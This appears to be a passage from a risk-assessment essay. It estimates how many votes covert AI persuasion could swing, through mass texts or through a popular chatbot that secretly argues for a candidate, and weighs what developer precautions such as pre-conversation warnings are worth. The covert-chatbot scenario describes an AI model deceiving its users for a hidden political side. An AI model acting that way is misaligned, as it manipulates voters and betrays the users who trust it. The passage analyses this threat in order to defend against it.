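A developer has to choose its precautions before the election, when nobody knows the margin. Suppose the polls suggest that every result from a two-point win for one candidate to a two-point win for the other is equally likely. Those results span 1.6 million votes, and each switched vote moves the margin by two, so:

chance of changing the winner = 2 × votes gained ÷ 1,600,000

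The decision rule then gives the most a precaution is worth. A short warning before a conversation reduced AI persuasion by about 46 percent in the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). The table is based on the assumptions that the warning removes the same fraction of the loss and that a wrongly decided election costs the country $10 billion.

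| Route | Votes gained | Chance of changing the winner | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, low end | 100 | 1 in 8,000 | $575,000 |
| Text messages, high end | 8,100 | 1 in 99 | $47 million |
| Popular chatbot, low end | 2,000 | 1 in 400 | $11.5 million |
| Popular chatbot, high end | 162,000 | 1 in 5 | $930 million |

A precaution that costs $500,000 is worth taking in every row. One that costs $5 million is worth taking for the popular chatbot even at the low end, but for text messages it is worth taking only at the high end. The decision for text messages should therefore rest on the average gain, which is about 2,200 votes, more than twice the middle estimate of 900, because a lognormal range has a long upper tail. On that average the precaution is worth up to about $12.6 million, so the developer should pay the $5 million.

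These figures assume that an attempt is certain. If the chance of an attempt is one in five, every figure in the last column falls by four-fifths. The warning would also be less effective against a covert group, which would leave it out of its texts unless the developer could force it to appear. Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine may not help, since Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

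The $10 billion loss is the least certain number, and many people would put it at zero if the country's own parties ran the same chatbots openly.

### An assessment that an honest assessor could sign

An assessor who had done this work could sign the following statement:

A covert group that used this model to text 10 million voters would probably gain between 100 and 8,100 votes. That would not overturn a half-point margin among 40 million voters, but it could decide a much closer election. If the same model secretly argued for a candidate inside a chatbot that 10 million voters already use, the gain would probably be between 2,000 and 162,000 votes, which could overturn a half-point margin. Inexpensive precautions are justified in both cases, and stronger ones for the popular chatbot. Nobody has measured how a covert chatbot changes votes in a real election, and the estimates leave out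 repeated conversations, the rival campaign's response, and people who hear the chatbot's arguments secondhand. They also don't establish how much harm a wrongly decided election does, or when one-sided persuasion becomes manipulation.

The assessor could not check the first estimate by running a trial, even on everyone who receives the group's texts. Using the middle values, contacting a voter raises the probability of gaining that vote by 0.009 percentage points. A trial would need about 480 million people in each arm to distinguish that effect from chance, and the country has 40 million voters.

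Another laboratory experiment could at best settle one of the four factors, the change per conversation, which would shrink the range from 9 times either way to about 6.7 (3^√3). Counting voters' conversations with persuasive chatbots would settle two, the number of people reached and the share who engage, and would shrink the range to about 4.7 (3^√2).

The assessor could also use the count to judge whether the threat is more like the text messages or the popular chatbot, a difference that matters more than any likely improvement in the model. A developer could estimate the count for its own services from the logs of a previous election, without experimenting on anyone. Those logs would miss the use of open-weight models, so the assessor would also need phone companies' records of mass political texts.
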